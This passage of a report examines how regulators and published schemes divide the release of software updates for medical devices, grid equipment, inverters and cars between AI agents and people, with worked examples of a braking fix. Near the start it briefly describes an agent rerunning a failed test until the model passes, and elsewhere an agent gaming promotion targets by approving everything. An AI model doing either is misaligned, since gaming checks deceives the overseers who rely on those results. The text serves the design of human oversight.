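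The agent's role would have to be in the plan from the start. If the plan calls for engineers to review each retrained model, a maker that gives this review to an agent departs from the plan. According to the FDA, such a departure generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which means it is unlawful to sell, and the agency can go to court to seize it. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, so a maker couldn't extend the agent's authority in the small steps that Barnes and colleagues expect in ordinary software.

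The rules for failed tests would also constrain an agent. If a retrained model fails a test, the maker should record the failure and not release the model. The maker may test again only if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the planned change. An agent would break the plan if it repeated the test until the model passed, much as the models in Epoch AI's experiment repeated their training runs.

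A plan works poorly for unexpected faults because the maker has to describe each change beforehand in enough detail for the FDA to see how it will be tested. The FDA's guidance covers only software that uses AI, although the law allows plans for other devices. The guidance includes rollback as something for the maker to consider, with a sample question about whether there will be criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable".

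### How the EU treats changes to medical devices

In the EU, makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally deal with a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a maker whose device has a technical documentation certificate needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. The regulation as adopted has no general equivalent of the FDA's advance plan.

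Older devices with certificates under the previous EU rules may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, but only if the maker makes no "significant change" to their design or purpose. EU guidance generally counts a new algorithm or a major change of operating system as significant, but not an ordinary bug fix or security update. A maker might therefore hold back a useful improvement because releasing it would end the device's right to stay on sale under the transition rules. An agent that sorted updates for both markets would need separate rules for each, because the same update could need approval in only one of them.

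### Changes to grid equipment

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for the high-voltage grid and its larger power plants, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Utilities sort their control systems into high, medium and low impact by how much harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. The standards on configuration changes, patches and suppliers apply mainly to the high and medium groups.

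Under the current standard on configuration changes, CIP-010, a utility keeps a record of each system's approved software and settings and must authorise any departure from it. FERC approved a revision in March 2026 that will take effect in 2028, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) explains. The new text, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, concentrates on changes that alter how a system's security controls behave, which can include new firmware and patches. For these, the utility must:

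- authorise the change
- check who issued the software and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so
- test the change first if the system is high impact, either in a separate environment or carefully on the live system, and record how the test environment differed from the real one
- verify that the change hasn't weakened the security controls.

The list of acceptable evidence includes "Change records authorizing systems to automate changes", so a utility can authorise a tool once and let it make a series of changes. An auditor might not accept such a record for an AI agent, because the agent can choose steps that nobody listed when the utility authorised it. A record that limits the agent to named systems, kinds of update and hours of the day would be easier to defend.

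These tests cover only security, so an update can pass them and still leave the equipment unable to do its job. For example, the wrong droop setting at the Hornsdale battery did not affect passwords, firewalls or event logs, so a check of security controls would not have caught it. Other standards and contracts cover performance, so the utility itself needs to connect performance checks to its update process.

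NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires a utility to evaluate newly released security patches at least every 35 days to see which apply to its systems. Within another 35 days, the utility must install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A patch released just after one evaluation can therefore wait about 70 days before the utility must install it or write a plan. By comparison, CISA gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

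The utility sets the timeframe in its plan and can use that time to shield the equipment and test the patch. To extend the timeframe or revise the plan, it needs approval from its CIP Senior Manager (the executive responsible for meeting the standards) or the manager's delegate. An agent could do the 35-day evaluation, since the standard allows someone else to do it on the utility's behalf. The agent could also draft the plan, but it couldn't approve an extension.

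CIP-013 requires a utility to have a plan for managing the risks of buying control systems from suppliers. The plan must include procedures for learning about suppliers' security flaws and incidents, checking their software and controlling their remote access. The senior manager or a delegate must approve it at least every 15 months. In September 2025 FERC told NERC to extend the supply-chain standards to more network-connected equipment within 18 months of the order taking effect.

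A utility remains legally responsible for work it gives to a supplier. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that the utility must still prove compliance, and that auditors may want the supplier's documents overnight or ask its experts to explain its controls. If a supplier's agent chose and installed a patch, the utility would need a record of what the agent did and someone who could explain it, and its contract with the supplier should require both.

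### The gap for home inverters and batteries

NERC's standards mostly don't cover home solar inverters and batteries. The US law behind those standards excludes equipment used in local distribution, the lower-voltage network that supplies homes. NERC also sorts systems by impact, and a power plant's control systems can be rated medium impact when the plant reaches 1,500 megawatts at a single location. The 600,000 home inverters that could exhaust continental Europe's fastest reserve have twice that capacity in total, but each is at a different home, so none comes near the threshold.

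FERC has accepted the same reasoning about small systems within the high-voltage grid. In March, FERC (2026) issued a rule approving stronger protection for low-impact systems, because attackers could use many of them in a coordinated attack. Utilities will have to authenticate remote users and protect the information used to do so. The rule doesn't cover an inverter maker's connection to people's homes.

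In Europe, Lithuania has gone furthest in restricting remote access. Since May 2025 its law has barred suppliers from countries it regards as a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts, which is far larger than a typical home system. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new EU Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on high-risk suppliers in critical sectors such as energy.

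These measures govern who can access the equipment. None of them limits how much capacity one maker may update at once, so a faulty update from a trusted maker could still switch off several hundred thousand inverters.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, including home equipment. It excludes medical devices and type-approved vehicles, which have their own rules. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to fix security flaws without delay throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and provide the fixes free. Where technically feasible, they will also have to send security fixes separately from new features, so an agent would have fewer effects to check in each update.

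The maker must turn on automatic updates by default where they suit the product, and let users opt out or postpone them. China's rule for cars is nearly the opposite, because it requires the user to confirm each update. According to the Act's introductory text, automatic updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings, where they could interrupt operations.

For home inverters, fixing flaws "without delay" could conflict with protecting the grid. An agent told to patch every device as fast as possible might update more capacity in one night than the grid could safely lose. A maker could argue that updating in batches doesn't count as delay when the batches are necessary, but the Act doesn't specify how long they may take.

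The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A maker may also have to report an attack that uses its update system to spread malicious code. As with a US vehicle recall, the maker must still report a problem it has fixed, so an agent that finds an attack should alert the people responsible at once.

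### Whether the AI Act covers a release agent

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. It is unclear whether a release agent belongs in this group.

The Act defines a safety component as one that either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. An agent that sends firmware to substations could meet the second condition, since a bad release might cut off a hospital's power. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. It also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

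On that narrower reading, the group would probably include an agent that watches the grid and disconnects inverters to prevent a blackout, but not one that only schedules security patches. An agent at the inverter maker is harder to classify than one at the grid operator, because the maker doesn't manage the electricity supply. A company could reduce the uncertainty by using separate agents to schedule patches and disconnect inverters.

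If an agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that it be designed so people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its decisions and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. An agent could therefore release updates by itself under Article 14 if trained staff could follow its work and stop it in time.

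These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this group, so a company should check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

### Where the rules require a person

The rules differ in how closely they tie a person to a release.

| Rules | What must be decided before release | Who answers for it | Does the text require a person? |
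|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Whether the change needs a submission or fits an approved plan | The maker | Yes, to authorise the release of a product |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Whether the notified body must approve the change | The maker | Yes, to be responsible for checks before release |
| NERC standards | Whether to authorise the change, and whether the software is genuine | The utility | For extending or revising a patch plan, and for approving the supplier plan |
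| Cyber Resilience Act | Whether the update keeps the product secure | The maker | For signing the product's declaration of conformity, but not for each update |
| AI Act, if the agent is high-risk | Whether people can oversee the agent effectively | The agent's provider and the company using it | Yes, to oversee the agent, but not to approve each update |

The medical rules come closest to requiring a human decision on the release itself. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier requirements. The standard requires the maker to record which person authorises the release of a product. In the EU, a maker must have access to a qualified person responsible for ensuring that devices are properly checked before release.

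Neither text specifies whether that person must look at every update. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, which suggests that someone could authorise a tightly defined series of updates in advance. If a maker recorded only an AI agent's name for a change outside such a series, it would have trouble showing that it had met the standard.

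## Dividing release decisions between agents and people

Outside the medical rules, the law leaves most companies free to choose who or what releases an update. Researchers and companies have published several schemes for making this choice, usually as a series of levels that give an agent increasing authority. Few of these schemes cover machines that can hurt people.

### Trust tiers for a web service

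Baqar and colleagues wrote the most detailed scheme for software releases. It has four trust tiers, and an agent must meet a target before it moves up to the next tier.

| Tier | What the agent may do | Example | Target for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Recommend only | Suggest which test failures matter | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations |
| T1 | Act after a person approves | Propose a rollback | 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions |
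| T2 | Act alone within narrow limits | Roll back a trial version that serves up to 20% of traffic | 95% success over 100 releases, with no policy violations |
| T3 | Act fully, with continuous audit and an off switch | Widen a release | None |

The scheme also covers six kinds of decision and sets limits on each.

| Decision | What the agent reads | What it can choose | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
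| Test failures | Logs, past results, test coverage | Retry, set the test aside, or fail the release | Maximum retries and tests set aside |
| Security gate | How severe a flaw is, and whether attackers can reach it | Block, allow, or propose a fix | Critical flaws always block |
| Trial results | Error rates, response times, service targets | Widen, pause, roll back, or adjust features | Service targets and a cap on exposed traffic |
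| Health of the live service | Load, memory, alerts | Add capacity or roll back | No action if alerts are noisy |
| Feature switches | Usage and errors by user group | Turn a feature up, down or off | Rate limits and an off switch |
| Incidents | Measurements and logs | Follow a repair procedure, roll back, or write a report | A person approves destructive operations |

A separate policy program checks each action the agent proposes. For example, it allows a rollback if the agent's confidence is above 0.8 and the new version is still in its trial. Otherwise it blocks the action or refers the decision to a person. Some rules, such as the ban on releasing software with a critical security flaw, have no exceptions. Others only trigger a warning. For example, if responses take longer than 150 milliseconds, the release continues gradually with closer monitoring.

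Parts of this approach would suit cars poorly. The confidence score comes from the same agent whose judgement is in doubt. Taking no action when alerts are noisy could also leave cars on the road with a fault while someone works out what the alerts mean, so pausing the release would be safer.

The case study involved a web dashboard with about 5,000 users at a time. The agent spent two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. It never reached T3, so the study gives no evidence about agents that widen releases by themselves. However, the agent did adjust feature switches, which the scheme gives as an example of T3 authority, so the boundaries were not strictly kept. The table and the text disagree on whether people overrode 12.6 or 14.3 per cent of its decisions.

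An agent could move up these tiers without being able to recognise a bad release. If 98.4 per cent of changes cause no incident, as the FCA found, an agent that approved everything would easily beat the 85 and 95 per cent targets. It would also meet the 90 per cent target if its approvers rarely refused anything. It would be better to test whether the agent catches planted faults, as it is for human reviewers.

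### Schemes for devices, vehicles and power grids

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, address this problem with a scheme for agents that help run power grids. Its levels go from A0, with no agent, to A5, where the agent runs a whole cycle of work under supervision. Evidence for moving an agent up a level must come from rare operating conditions, because a long record of ordinary days shows little about how it handles an emergency. Operators must also recheck the level whenever the agent's memory or tools change. At the top two levels, they withdraw the agent in drills to test whether staff can take over in time.

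The scheme covers grid operation, not software updates, and the few existing prototypes of grid-operating agents work only in simulators. Its rules for promotion and drills would still suit a release agent. *Soei* (2026), a scheme for coding agents, also demotes an agent automatically if its results get worse, for example after an upgrade to its model.

The closest match to a fleet is a tutorial from AWS on updating connected devices, such as factory sensors. An agent sends new firmware to 5 per cent of the devices, then 20 per cent, then the rest in batches of up to 500. After each wave, it follows these rules:

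- If more than 98 per cent of the devices succeed, it continues.
- Between 95 and 98 per cent, it pauses and retries if the only problem is lost connections. Otherwise it rolls back.
- Below 95 per cent, or if any device keeps restarting, it rolls back.

In its tutorial, AWS recommends adding human approval before an update's full rollout. AWS demonstrated the agent on 100 simulated devices, so the tutorial provides a design and a working example but no evidence from a real fleet.

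The rules are part of the agent's instructions, and AWS lets the agent depart from them in new situations, so they constrain it less than they appear to. For instance, if every failure involves the same hardware version, the agent may pause instead of rolling back. The health check looks for lost connections, repeated restarts and wrong versions, so a car that installed the update correctly but then braked badly would count as a success. The first wave consists of the least critical devices, which limits the harm but may reveal little about how the update will affect more critical ones.

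In the car industry, *GoNoGo* (2024) and *GateLens* (2025) describe agents that analyse test data for the people who decide on releases. GateLens is in use, and most of its problems came from ambiguous questions rather than faulty reasoning. For example, a manager who asks whether "the brake tests" passed could get a correct answer about the wrong version.

*ZGCM-1* has a five-level scale for putting AI models into service, and the main choice is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, an agent manages a staged release, but people approve the full release and any rollback with serious consequences. At level 4, the agent makes both decisions itself within authorised limits. The agent gives suggestions at level 1, runs a predefined process at level 2, and also sets its own goals at level 5. Eight of the project's nine core contributors rated their own deployment work at level 4 and the ninth chose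 level 2, but these ratings are opinions about software on servers, which people can usually restart.

The higher levels are still mostly theoretical. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 AI systems for running online services. Fourteen gave advice, six investigated problems without changing anything, and two could change the systems they managed. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in live use.

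### Five tests for a decision

The schemes have different numbers of levels, but they rely on much the same questions:

- **Can the company undo the action?** ExxonMobil's engineers, in *Separating Capability from Permission*, count saving code to a shared repository as reversible, but not sending a command to a chemical process. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this doesn't depend on who authorised the action. Human approval can't make a dangerous command reversible.
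- **How many machines does it affect?** Baqar and colleagues limit automatic rollback to 20 per cent of traffic, and AWS limits each batch to 500 devices.
- **Is the evidence independent of the agent?** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that approvers form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation.
- **Is there time to ask someone?** Zhang and colleagues note that a person can't properly study every plan if the grid needs a new one every 15 minutes.
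- **Does the action expose more machines to danger, or fewer?** Baqar and colleagues imply this test by letting an agent roll back a trial at T2 but widen a release only at T3.

### Who would make each decision

Pausing a rollout is the decision best suited to an agent under these tests, because it changes no installed software. Changing the limits is the least suited, because one new threshold can affect every later release and there is nearly always time to ask a person.

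Wrongly classifying a change as not safety-relevant can remove the checks that would have caught a fault, even though the classification doesn't directly affect any machine. An agent could therefore be allowed to move a change into a stricter category on its own, but need a person's agreement to move it into a looser one. Similarly, an agent could reject test evidence on its own, but acceptance would depend on records it can't edit.

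A signature on an update is hard to take back, because machines will keep accepting the package unless the maker blocks it. Signing needs little judgement, though, so a program can do it after checking the test record. A poor choice of trial group harms few cars at first but weakens the evidence for every later stage. A program can pick part of the group at random, and an agent can suggest additions.

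Widening a release and sending out an emergency fix both put new software on more machines, but usually only widening leaves time to ask a person for approval. Rollback is harder to assign to either an agent or a person, because the old software may have its own dangers. A company can correct a notice to users or regulators but can't unsend it, so an agent is better suited to drafting notices than to sending them.

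Supporters of the four views would divide these decisions differently. None has published a position on all ten, so many of the entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Decision | Agents decide within limits | Accountable people decide | Fixed rules decide, agents object | Update seldom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a change as safety-relevant | Agent, with unclear cases going to a person | Engineer | Rule, and an agent can make the category stricter | Owner's engineers |
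| Accept test evidence | Agent, using independent records | Engineer | Rule, unless an agent objects | Owner's engineers, after their own tests |
| Sign the package | Program, once checks pass | Program, once a named person authorises it | Program, once the rules pass | Supplier signs, and the owner verifies |
| Choose the trial group | Agent, up to a maximum size | Engineer, with an agent's suggestions | Rule | Owner, starting with spare equipment |
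| Widen the rollout | Agent for low-risk updates, otherwise a person | Person | Rule, unless an agent objects | Owner, at a planned shutdown |
| Pause the rollout | Agent | Agent or person, with prompt review | Agent or rule | Anyone |
| Roll back | Agent, if the maker has tested the rollback | Person, apart from a device's own recovery | Tested rule | Owner |
| Send an emergency fix | Agent in cases approved beforehand | Person on call | Rule with a shorter set of tests | Owner, after isolating the equipment |
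| Change the limits | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Tell users and regulators | Person, using an agent's draft | Person | Person | Person |

The views agree on the last two rows and nearly agree on pausing. They differ most over widening, rolling back and emergency fixes.

A maker doesn't have to divide decisions the same way for every update. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team lets an agent install routine patches to third-party code by itself, but a person must approve the plan for any change to the login system. The team records these choices and revises them as evidence comes in. A carmaker could likewise set different rules for map updates and brake updates.

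### A braking fix for 400,000 cars

Suppose a carmaker has 400,000 cars whose brakes sometimes lose power assistance in cold weather. This happens about once in 2 million car-days, or once every five days across the fleet. The maker sends a fix to 4,000 randomly chosen cars and compares them with 4,000 similar cars on the old software.

After five days, the updated cars have had nine reported cases of unexpected braking and the other cars have had four. If the update made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 13 per cent of the time. But if the update caused the five extra cases, installing it on the full fleet would cause about 100 extra cases a day.

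An agent reads the reports and finds that six of the nine cars have the same type of radar. This could be a lead or a coincidence, since half of all the cars in the trial have that radar.

If agents can decide within limits, the agent pauses the rollout at once and asks for more data from the cars already in the trial. It might also propose continuing the rollout to cars that have the other radar. But this is braking software and the evidence is unclear, so under Mehta's risk scoring the proposal would almost certainly go to a person.

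If accountable people make the release decisions, the agent prepares the comparison and a brake engineer decides whether to pause, continue or withdraw the fix. Ideally, the engineer reads the nine reports before seeing the radar theory, which could otherwise influence how the engineer interprets them.

Under fixed rules, the answer depends on the rule the maker wrote before the trial. Suppose the rule stops a rollout if the updated cars have more than twice as many cases as the others. Nine is more than twice four, so the rollout stops, even if the agent is sure that the radar explains everything. If the limit were three times as many, the update would pass, but the agent could still hold it back. Maiorano built a similar gate for AI software. It turns measurements into one of three results: promote, hold or roll back.

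Someone who prefers infrequent updates would probably have tested the fix for longer and combined it with the next planned update. Every 30 days of delay would lead to about six more losses of brake assistance.

In this example, all four views lead to a pause. A three-day pause means about 0.6 extra losses of assistance on average, because most of the fleet still has the old fault. If there is a one in ten chance that the update is causing the unexpected braking, releasing it to every car would add an average of ten cases a day and prevent one loss of assistance every five days. So pausing is better unless a loss of assistance is at least 50 times as harmful as a case of unexpected braking.

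If the rates held for ten more days, the totals would be 27 and 12, a gap that chance alone would produce only about 1 per cent of the time. The fixed rule would still block the update, but Mehta's agent would have good grounds to propose withdrawing it, and the engineer's decision would be much easier.

### When the rollback is risky too

The pause leaves 4,000 cars on the new software. If that software is faulty, those cars will have about one extra case of unexpected braking a day. On the old software, they would lose brake assistance only about once in 500 days, so reverting to it seems the obvious choice.

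But suppose the rollback fails in one car in 2,000 and leaves it unable to start, so that about two of the 4,000 cars need a tow. If the update is certainly faulty, two tows are worth accepting. If there is a one in ten chance that it is faulty, rolling back prevents on average one case of unexpected braking every ten days, and it may be reasonable to collect a few more days of data first. After a full release, a rollback with the same failure rate would strand about 200 cars, unless the maker rolled back in stages and noticed the problem early.

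AWS's method would not solve this problem because it rolls back only devices that failed to update, and all 4,000 cars installed the fix correctly. The maker needs a rule based on how the cars brake.

One workable division lets an agent roll back the trial group if the maker has rehearsed that exact rollback, and requires a person to approve anything larger. This resembles level 3 in *ZGCM-1*, except that the maker decides in advance which rollbacks are serious enough to need approval, so the agent doesn't have to decide during an incident.

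### An emergency fix at night

Suppose that at 2 am an attacker is disabling 40 cars an hour through a flaw in their software. Engineers have a new fix for all 400,000 cars, but they have hardly tested it. The fix has a 2 per cent chance of disabling 4,000 cars, an expected loss of 80 cars.

Baqar and colleagues allow 15 minutes for a person to respond to an urgent request. In that time, the attacker would disable about ten more cars. Asking is worthwhile if the person can remove more than an eighth of the fix's risk, perhaps by noticing that one car model shouldn't receive it. If the request waited six hours for the office to open, the attacker would disable about 240 more cars, three times the expected loss from releasing the fix immediately. The maker therefore needs a qualified person on call as well as a rule that someone must approve the release.

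The scheme doesn't specify what happens if nobody answers. A cautious maker could let the agent turn off the vulnerable function with a tested switch and call a second person. Supporters of delegation might also let it send a fix that people had already prepared and approved for this kind of attack. A fix written that night would fail four of the five tests, because it would affect every car, expose them all to new software, have little independent evidence behind it and might be hard to undo. Lack of time is the only argument for letting an agent release it, and using the switch would give people more time.

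The person who answers the call also has to know who is in charge. Barnes and colleagues warn that unclear authority between an agent and an on-call engineer can delay a response or lead them to take conflicting actions. For example, the engineer might restore the old software while the agent is still sending out the new version. A rule would prevent this if it let the agent pause installations and supply information after an engineer takes over, but not start or restart anything until the engineer hands control back.
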